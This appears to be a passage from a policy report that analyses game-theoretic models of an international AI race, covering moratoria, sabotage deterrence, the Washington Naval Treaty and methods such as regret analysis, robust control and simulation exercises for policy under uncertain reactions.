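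The paper argues that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly. It cites open letters, polls in which about 60 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the AI safety institutes that several countries then founded. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds like a belief that *W* is close to 1. Polls also don't measure *C*, because *C* compares a disaster with the value a government puts on victory. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, leaves open whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today.

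### Three games and their advice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Exactly one country develops AGI. It receives *A* and the other receives *B*, and if either country accelerated, both lose *c*. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is below one half. A country that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

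If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger, there are two equilibria, one where both accelerate and one where both hold back. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, the second equilibrium appears when *c* passes 2 (own calculation). However large *c* is, a country never does better by holding back alone, because its rival's acceleration has already imposed the full cost. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a leader that pauses alone may still prevent a disaster by winning.

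In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the belief that motivates racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a rival might go to war to stop the project, a loss of control would threaten the state that built the system, and whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions. They conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone, a situation they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0 (their printed table seems to swap the last two numbers).

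With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. Verification could then be far from perfect, as Katzke and Futerman say. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the rival would have to be at least 50 per cent likely to hold back (own calculations). If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a state would do better to race even if it trusted its rival to hold back.

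| Model | If both states hold back | Best reply to a rival that races |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | One still develops AGI, without the extra danger | Race |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | One still wins, safely | Race, or pause if the feared cost is high enough |
| Katzke and Futerman | Neither develops superintelligence | Race |

The choice of model therefore settles much of the advice before anyone estimates a number. An adviser who starts from the prisoner's dilemma will look for ways to win or to change the payoffs, while one who starts from the trust dilemma will recommend inspections. Whether a state should ever stop alone also depends on an assumption about who causes the danger.

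The result depends just as much on what "pause" means. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a pause takes no time and still ends with a safe superintelligence, which the leader will probably own. If the moratorium instead left both states without superintelligence, the leader in the example would break the agreement unless it valued the status quo at more than 0.37, its payoff from racing alone (own calculation). The model therefore gives much more support to a pause that leads to a safe system than to a permanent ban.

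### What years of waiting would change

The model holds its four quantities fixed, but a moratorium would give both states time and reason to change them. The gap could widen if the leader kept working in secret. In the example, the laggard no longer wants to pause once the gap grows from 0.1 to about 0.122 (own calculation). American chip controls could therefore make China less willing to accept a moratorium by widening the gap.

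The laggard could also narrow the gap by learning from published work. It would then be more willing to pause, but the leader would be less willing to hold back alone. With *C* at 5 and the other values as before, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium. Once the gap falls below 0.083, a mutual race becomes possible again (own calculation). Ordinary research could also reduce technological uncertainty by making it clearer how to build superintelligence. A fall in σ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the cost needed for a mutual pause from 1.19 to 2.79.

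Beliefs about the danger may be the easiest to change. A new government might mistake several quiet years under a moratorium for evidence that racing is safe, although nobody has raced. Safety research could also make racing somewhat less dangerous. In the example, the mutual pause ends if the states lower their estimate of the risk of racing from 15 per cent to 14.2 per cent, as long as racing gains them the same speed. If the speed gained shrinks with the risk, as the model assumes, the pause ends at about 13.6 per cent (own calculations).

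A small change in perceived risk would greatly reduce both states' payoffs. At a risk of 14 per cent with the same speed gain, both states race. The leader's payoff falls from 0.73 to 0.21 and the laggard's from 0.27 to −0.19, although racing is hardly any safer than before. A greater fear of disaster allows the moratorium to survive at lower perceived risks. If *C* is 10, a mutual race becomes possible only when the perceived risk drops to about 7.8 per cent, and the pause remains an equilibrium down to 5.2 per cent (own calculations). Perceived risk could also rise, for instance if researchers found that existing systems were harder to control than they had thought.

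Some responses would help a moratorium. In a repeated version of their game, Abraham and colleagues let countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives, with the same chance of arrival in every round. If accelerating brings a country a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives, and the chance of arrival is 50 per cent a round, the baseline pace must earn 1 more per round than accelerating alone to sustain cooperation. If the chance is 10 per cent, it must earn only 0.11 more (own calculations from their condition). Abraham and colleagues hold the chance fixed whatever the countries do, which they list as a limitation. If restraint lowered the chance and so delayed AGI, the agreement would become easier to keep.

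### Battleships, cruisers and chips

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 shows how states behave when an agreement limits one kind of weapon. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. It also stopped most new construction of these ships for ten years. It limited smaller warships to 8-inch guns and 10,000 tons each, but did not limit their number.

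The navies turned to cruisers and built many of them up to both limits. In 1930, the London Naval Treaty capped these heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Japan then built large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which counted as light cruisers, and replaced these with 8-inch guns after it left the treaties. The London treaty also exempted most ships below 600 tons, so Japan put heavy armament on small torpedo boats. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and about 100 sailors died. That December, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

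The treaty still had an effect despite the shift to cruisers. The 1930 limits allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers, about a third of its battleship allowance (own arithmetic), and a cruiser could not do a battleship's job. Britain and Japan would have built some of the cruisers anyway, because they had sea routes to protect. The main limits lasted almost fifteen years, until one party no longer wanted them.

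Katzke and Futerman would similarly leave narrow military AI, such as autonomous drones, to separate agreements. They expect a treaty on all military AI to fail, because inspectors would struggle to tell military systems from civilian ones without seeing national security secrets. A superintelligence project should be easier to identify, since it would need the largest data centres. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power. A moratorium would give a state that wanted to cheat a strong reason to work on both methods.

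During a pause, a state can move chips from permitted work to a forbidden project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries keep adding compute. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen frontier. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips. The leader has to detect and respond to a secret advance within that time, so monitoring must become stricter as the pause continues, until its burden outweighs the agreement's benefit to one of the countries.

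In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Safety research that both countries carry out and verify extends it to 25.5 months, because it makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. In the previous model it has the opposite effect, because safer racing weakens the pause. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any of these periods.

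Gan again assumes that compute doubles every six months. But if nobody could train a better model, investors would have less reason to pay for data centres. If the doubling time rose to about 17 months, the agreement in the example would last five years. Governments might instead stockpile chips in case the agreement failed. If compute doubled every four months, the agreement would last only about 11 months (own calculations from Gan's equations, with the critical response time unchanged). A treaty that limited the construction of data centres would therefore be much more durable than one that limited only training.

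### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a voluntary halt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a state to sabotage any rival AI project that seems about to give the rival lasting dominance. They want to turn the threat of sabotage into stable deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would announce in advance which activities they would not tolerate, above all AI research that runs without human involvement, and would respond with mild measures before escalating.

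The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which an attacker expects retaliation after it strikes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that an AGI race has no such second strike, because the winner would dominate its rival. A threat of sabotage therefore has to work before the project succeeds, by making success unlikely.

Deterrence requires projects to remain visible and vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to harden theirs against attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that projects are vulnerable now because frontier data centres are too large to hide easily and security at most labs is lax. Protecting them would take time and money that a developer needs for the race. But labs chose their present level of security when no government was openly threatening to sabotage them.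 A credible threat would give them more reason to protect their projects, so the policy could reduce the vulnerability it depends on.

This report's own simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much protection would defeat the threat of sabotage. Suppose that a project costs 1 and is worth 10 if it succeeds, and that sabotage destroys the project but does its owner no other harm. The threat deters the owner if sabotage is at least 90 per cent likely to succeed. A rival that detects 95 per cent of projects and stops 95 per cent of those it detects would barely reach that level. If the owner can spend another 0.3 on secrecy and protection, it will go ahead if these measures reduce the chance of successful sabotage to below 87 per cent.

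The threat is harder to escape if the owner also expects to lose from the conflict that follows sabotage. If that loss is 10, a 45 per cent chance of being stopped is enough to deter the owner. But the policy then relies on the danger of war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once projects could resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of a military strike would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

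Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a state may go ahead despite the threat because it would lose the project whether it stopped voluntarily or was sabotaged. They reply that deterrence can be useful even then. It could steer the state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend on protection, and if the state hardened its project in defiance of warnings, it would reveal its intentions. The last point is weaker than it looks, because a state might harden its project only to stop thieves.

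Rehman and colleagues also fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold fears that a sudden advance could catch states unprepared. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, with or without their policy. That is a fair reply, but a policy of keeping states ready to attack could still make a mistaken attack more likely. David Abecassis objects that fully automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years and say that states could draw earlier red lines if necessary.

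Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either side could gain a decisive lead, since China and the United States are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a short lead into a very long one. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* says the case for deterrence starts from the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination. If governments don't share that belief, they have little reason to risk a conflict over a rival's data centre. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and an American threat to attack its projects might persuade it to race.

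Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to a treaty, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. A treaty's inspections would also keep projects visible without espionage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, instead recommends mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a crisis. This advice conflicts with deterrence, which depends on projects staying easy to sabotage. If only one side became resilient, it could threaten its rival's projects while its own were safe, and the rival would have good reason to fear that the resilient side was preparing to race.

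## How to analyse policy when the parameters react

The original race model may be enough for a policy change that is modest in Leeper and Zha's sense. For larger changes, break-even analysis is the easiest check, since it requires only the model and some arithmetic. It gives a clear answer when the break-even response is very small or very large, but many cases fall in between. For example, secrecy between two moderately hostile labs stops being the safer policy if it raises their enmity from 0.5 to about 0.66, and nobody knows whether it would.

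### Regret

In such cases an adviser can compare policies by their regret, which is the gap between a policy's result in a given situation and the best result available in that situation. The table uses the risks of disaster calculated earlier from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, and the regrets are this report's own calculation.

| | Enmity stays at 0.5 | Secrecy would raise enmity to 1 | Largest regret |
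|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 18.75% | 33.3% | 10.4 points |
| Openness | 22.9% | 22.9% | 4.2 points |

Openness has the smaller maximum regret, so an adviser who wants to limit the maximum regret would recommend it. An adviser who is willing to put a probability on the reaction would recommend secrecy only if the chance that secrecy raises enmity to 1 is below about 29 per cent.

Regret depends heavily on which situations the adviser considers possible. If enmity could rise no higher than 0.75, the largest regret would be 2.6 points for secrecy and still 4.2 for openness, so the advice would switch from openness to secrecy. The two policies have the same largest regret when the highest enmity considered possible is about 0.80.

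Adding another policy can also reverse the ranking. Suppose that a third policy carries a risk of 10 per cent if enmity stays the same and 40 per cent if it would rise. Its largest regret is 17.1 points, so nobody who minimises regret would choose it. But its presence raises openness's regret to 12.9 points if enmity stays the same, while secrecy's largest regret is still 10.4. The adviser would therefore switch from openness to secrecy (own calculations). The 29 per cent figure would not change, since it depends only on secrecy and openness.

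### Making the reaction a choice

Letting the players choose the reacting parameter within the model takes more work. In the two-lab game, the liability law raises *p*, the maximum risk of ruin that a reckless lab bears, from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose a lab can buy protection against the law, perhaps from an insurer, and that this brings its own *p* back to 0.4. Racing against a safe rival is then worth 73 points minus the price of the protection, and mutual safety is worth 59, so the lab will buy protection and race if the price is below 14 points.

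An insurer that took on the extra risk would expect to pay out 24.3 points. Labs can therefore defeat the law only if they find shelter from that risk for less than about 57 per cent of this amount (own calculations). A company lawyer could help the adviser judge whether they can.

But the price of shelter has become a primitive, and the law could change it. Demand from labs might attract new insurers, or the government might forbid subsidiaries with few assets. A model of the insurers would need assumptions about their capital and competitors, which the law might also affect, and so on without end. It is reasonable to stop when the remaining primitives would have to change more than anyone could plausibly change them to overturn the conclusion. Each extra choice in the model also adds parameters that nobody has measured. Heckman (2010) points out in *Building Bridges Between Structural and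 Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that complex models of this kind are less transparent and harder to replicate.

A government could skip the modelling and correct its estimates after each reaction, but this process may never end. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, noted that each change of policy requires new estimates, which lead to another change of policy. In most of the examples they tried, the process settled down, though not on the best policy. In some plausible examples it never settled, and the government's attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

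The liability law shows how little may separate the two outcomes (own calculation, with an invented reaction). Suppose a regulator wants to raise the risk labs actually bear by 0.12, just enough to make mutual safety an equilibrium. Labs work harder to escape a heavier law, shedding 20 per cent of a legal increase of 0.1, 40 per cent of an increase of 0.2, and so on in proportion. Each year the regulator measures the share that labs shed and adjusts the law to compensate. The legal increase climbs from 0.12 and levels off at 0.2.

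If labs instead shed 22 per cent of an increase of 0.1, and the share they shed grows in proportion to the increase, the law never levels off. By the eleventh revision, the regulator would have to set a risk above 100 per cent.

### Questions that need fewer stable numbers

Many policy questions require only that some combination of a model's parameters stay the same when the policy changes, a maxim Heckman attributes to Jacob Marschak. The combination is often easier to measure than the individual parameters.

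In two of the race models, the effect of a policy depends on a combination of parameters. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of more expensive compute depends on the ratio α/β, which compares the returns to compute in safety research and in performance. In Gan's model, contest sensitivity κ and the prize's share of the stakes π affect the labs' speed only through their product, so an adviser can predict how labs would respond to a higher safety share without knowing κ and π separately.

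Knowing the product is not enough to predict the effect of a tax that takes half the prize, because the effect also depends on the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If that share is half, the tax reduces it to a third and the product falls by 33 per cent. If the share is nine-tenths, the tax reduces it to 82 per cent and the product falls by only 9 per cent (own calculations). The adviser therefore has to work out which combination of parameters matters for each policy.

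The combination must also be policy-invariant. A tax on compute might leave α/β unchanged if labs economised equally in all their work. But customers pay for performance, so labs would probably look for savings in their performance work first. Heckman accepts that the method answers a narrower range of questions than a full model. It is least useful for an unprecedented policy such as a joint pause, because nobody can check from experience which combinations it would leave unchanged.

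### Robust control

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, consider a decision maker who suspects their model is slightly wrong. They use relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to limit how wrong the model can be. The decision maker then plays a game against an imaginary opponent, who distorts the model within that limit to do the most harm. A policy that does tolerably well in this game should do tolerably well for any error within that limit.

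QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* sets out a version in which the opponent can choose any distortion but incurs a penalty of θ times the square of that distortion. A large θ keeps the distortions small, and as θ grows without limit, the decision maker goes back to trusting the model completely.

Applied to secrecy, the opponent chooses the enmity *e* that maximises

(1 + *e*)²/12 − θ(*e* − 0.5)²,

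which is the risk of disaster under secrecy minus the penalty. If θ is 1, the opponent raises enmity only to 0.64, and the result is 20.5 per cent. This is below the 22.9 per cent risk under openness, so secrecy is still the better policy. If θ is 0.4, the opponent raises enmity to 0.89, the result is 23.7 per cent, and openness is better. The advice changes when θ is about 0.46 (own calculations, which assume that openness leaves enmity at 0.5).

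There is no obvious way to choose θ for an AI race. Macroeconomists can rule out distortions so large that past data would have exposed them, but there is almost no past data on AI races, so a wide range of values is defensible. Hansen and Sargent show in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that, in a standard class of problems, doubt about the model alters only the forecasting step. The cautious decision maker optimises in the usual way but uses more pessimistic forecasts, and θ determines how pessimistic they are.

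The imaginary opponent is also a poor stand-in for a lab, because a lab wants profit and has no interest in harm for its own sake. In the liability example, the opponent would give up any number of points to escape the law, but a real lab would give up no more than 14. Robust control can therefore protect a government against reactions that nobody has a reason to choose.

Worst-case reasoning can favour inaction too. Without the liability law, both labs race and expect 40.8 points each. With it, they expect 59 each if the law works, but an average of 30.6 if one of them cuts its own risk to 0.5 and both race. An adviser who looks only at the worst case would therefore reject the law, while one who minimises regret would accept it, because the largest regret is 10.2 points with the law and 18.2 without it. The law raises expected payoffs unless the chance of evasion is above 64 per cent (own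 calculations). The comparison also assumes that nothing gets worse if the government does nothing, but an adviser who considers bad reactions to a policy should also consider bad developments without it.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a method that relies on neither a single best model nor a single worst one. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts simulate a policy in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it.

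In an early application from 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology. Their simulation had thirty uncertain inputs, such as how quickly firms learn from each other about new equipment. They used a search algorithm to find 1,611 varied futures that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000. Emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures. Taxes alone and taxes combined with subsidies consistently did better than subsidies alone or no policy. The combination had lower regret than taxes alone, except where climate damage was slight or firms adopted new technology easily. They then had the computer search for plausible futures that contradicted their conclusions, and it found none.

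A LessWrong post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, proposes applying similar methods to AI by generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that perform well in almost all of them. Frelinger and Mueller don't use simulations, but they similarly advise the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

To analyse secrecy, the method would vary the enmity that results from it. If an analyst spaced the futures evenly between an enmity of 0.5 and 1, secrecy would be safer in 32 per cent of them. If the range ended at 0.8, it would be safer in 53 per cent (own calculation). These percentages depend on the analyst's choice of range and are not probabilities. The boundary of 0.66, below which secrecy is safer, is more useful because it doesn't depend on the range, and people who disagree about the odds can still agree on it.

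Race models also lack the half-century of data that Robalino and Lempert used to discard unrealistic futures. And the method tests a range of primitives more thoroughly than it tests the game's structure, because every future generated from a two-lab game has only two labs.

### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

Sometimes a government can choose a policy that works whatever the players believe. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Bergemann and Morris argue in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) that the field usually assumes too much common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. They study rules that work for a much wider range of beliefs.

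Auctions show the difference. If the highest bidder pays its own bid, each bidder has to guess what the others will offer, and a seller has to know those guesses to predict the result. If the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, a bidder who knows its own value for the item does best to bid that value, whatever it believes about the others. The problem is harder when one bidder's information affects what the item is worth to another. Bergemann and Morris use such an auction as the main example in *An Introduction to Robust Mechanism Design*. AI labs are in this harder situation, because one lab's evidence of danger should change its rivals' estimates of the danger.

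In the two-lab game, mutual safety becomes possible once *p* exceeds 0.515, but a lab's best choice stops depending on what it expects the other lab to do only once *p* exceeds 0.921. Starting from 0.4, the government would have to raise *p* about four and a half times as much to reach the second threshold as to reach the first (own calculation). The larger increase would be harder to pass and would give labs more reason to lobby against it.

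It also protects against only one kind of reaction. The government still has to know who the players are and what they stand to gain. A lab that can buy complete shelter for less than 14 points will race against a safe rival whether the law sets *p* at 0.6 or 0.93.

### Observing reactions as they happen

All these methods help an adviser cope with not knowing how the parameters will react to a policy. Governments and researchers could also learn more about these reactions, and this is easiest to plan before the policy starts.

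When a rule reaches some companies earlier than others, economists can compare the two groups. New York's AI law, for example, takes effect a year after California's. But the largest labs operate in both states and are unlikely to develop a separate model for each, so the earlier law probably changed their behaviour everywhere.

Rivalry can also distort a comparison between labs that a rule covers and labs that it doesn't. Suppose that a rule slows one lab by 10 per cent, and an uncovered rival speeds up by 5 per cent in response. The comparison shows a difference of 15 percentage points, which overstates how much the rule would slow each lab if it covered both. Heckman makes the related criticism that evaluations modelled on medical trials leave out the interactions between people that game theory studies.

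A government could still learn something by phasing in a rule across labs in random order. If it picked two of five labs to start early, there would be only ten possible pairs, so the most extreme result could arise by chance one time in ten. If the five started one at a time, there would be 120 possible orders, and the most extreme result could arise by chance less than one time in a hundred (own calculations). Random timing wouldn't remove the effects on rivals, but researchers could watch for them at each step.

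Laboratory experiments are not limited by the small number of AI labs. The version of the race experiment proposed earlier, in which players can pay to escape a higher risk, would measure a reaction directly. Testing a wider range of fees could also show whether players stop evading when the fee reaches around 14 points, as the two-course model predicts.

### Predictions made before the policy

A modeller can also publish a prediction after a policy is settled but before it takes effect, so that the model can't be adjusted to fit the results. The US rule on remote access to chips is a good candidate. The extra lag of 3.3 to 5.9 months calculated earlier can serve as the forecast that assumes Chinese labs find no substitutes. Anyone who expects them to find some should say how much smaller the increase in the lag will be. If both forecasts are public before the licensing deadline in February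 2027, the results could count against one of them.

Economists have run some such tests. In 1989 Heckman and Joseph Hotz took models of a job-training programme that were fitted to ordinary data, tested them on data from before the programme, and discarded those that failed. The remaining models closely matched the results of an experiment. According to Heckman, many economists had read a 1986 study by Robert LaLonde as proof that such models could not do this. Later work on other experiments, including a study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin of a school subsidy in Mexico, found the same result as Heckman and Hotz.

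This is encouraging, but no single trainee or family in those programmes could alter the job market or the subsidy. A leading AI lab can hire lobbyists, change the technology and influence its rivals. A race model that passed a test on data from before a policy might therefore do worse after it than the job-training models did.

### Simulation games

People playing officials and executives in a simulation game can make moves that no modeller had listed. Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has run since 2019, usually has four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and technology companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, a session takes four to five hours, and the game's creators have found that shorter versions do not work well.

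The game's creators report that companies generally start to race, and that they emphasise safety when talking to governments but often give it less priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, told Axios that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Most race models include neither war nor elections, and the game suggests that both are gaps in their structure.

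*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants acted as senior American officials meeting in a crisis. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal procedures. In the terms of the race models, participants' responses depended on how large they believed the prize was, so a policy that changes this belief could have a large effect.

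A later *Infinite Potential* report, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI accidentally causes a pandemic, and states and other groups race for similar weapons. The recommendations again depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely made existing biological threats worse or changed them fundamentally, and whether to restrict the models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Modellers could use these disagreements to decide which primitives to vary.

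Games are much weaker evidence about how often something will happen. Their designers choose the technology, the information and the length of play, so the players react within another set of assumptions. Participants also know that nobody will die or go bankrupt. The people who run the games mostly report patterns they noticed rather than controlled comparisons. Girven, who works on the RAND exercises, describes them as a way to rehearse a crisis response and find blind spots.

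Researchers could turn such a game into an experiment by changing one rule in a random half of the sessions. Suppose governments used force in 30 per cent of games under the old rule and 60 per cent under the new one. A study would need about 40 games under each rule to have a good chance of detecting the difference (own calculation), or eight times as many sessions as Shenk and colleagues report. Language models could play more cheaply, but *Humans Are More Diverse* gives good reason not to trust them as substitutes for people.

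### Policies that revise themselves

If nobody can predict how labs will react to a policy, governments can adapt it over time, but labs can anticipate the revisions as well as the original policy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that governments act early and keep regulation highly responsive to changing conditions.

Kydland and Prescott showed why this matters with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if people do build, protecting them with dams and levees becomes worthwhile. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It would have done better if it could have ruled out protection in advance, or if it had banned the houses. Economists call the best plan time-inconsistent because the government would later want to abandon it.

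Their general argument takes two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, *P*₁ and *P*₂, and people make decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂. Welfare *S* depends on all four. A change in the second policy has this total effect on welfare:

∂*S*/∂*P*₂ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*P*₂) + (∂*x*₁/∂*P*₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)].

The last term appears because people made their earlier decision, *x*₁, expecting the later policy. By the second period *x*₁ is in the past, so a government that does what is best from then on leaves that term out. The mistake does not come from ignorance or short-sightedness. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasises that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

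AI policy can face the same problem as flood plains, where people build because they expect the government to protect their houses later. A government might announce that labs must pay to protect any hospital or power grid that comes to depend on their systems. Once hospitals depend on those systems, the government would probably pay for the protection itself rather than let the systems fail. A lab that expects this has less reason to be careful about where it sells its systems.

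The usual remedy is a rule that the government can't easily abandon. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that such a rule makes official promises credible. A rule can still respond to events if the government specifies the responses in advance, so adaptive regulation doesn't have to be unpredictable. But players may then try to influence the triggers.

In the climate study's policies, some triggers are harder for companies to manipulate than others. The carbon tax would rise each year but fall back to its starting level in a global recession, which no single company could cause to lower its taxes. The subsidy would end once the clean technology reached a certain share of the market, so a producer would have a reason to hold back sales when the technology was just below that share. Robalino and Lempert did not examine how a legislature could make its successors keep to the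 plan.

An AI regulator could similarly lower a compute threshold on a published schedule instead of waiting for labs to reveal better methods. No lab could then delay the next step by hiding its progress. But the schedule would be too lax if methods improved faster than the regulator expected, and if the government stepped in to correct it, labs would come to expect further corrections.
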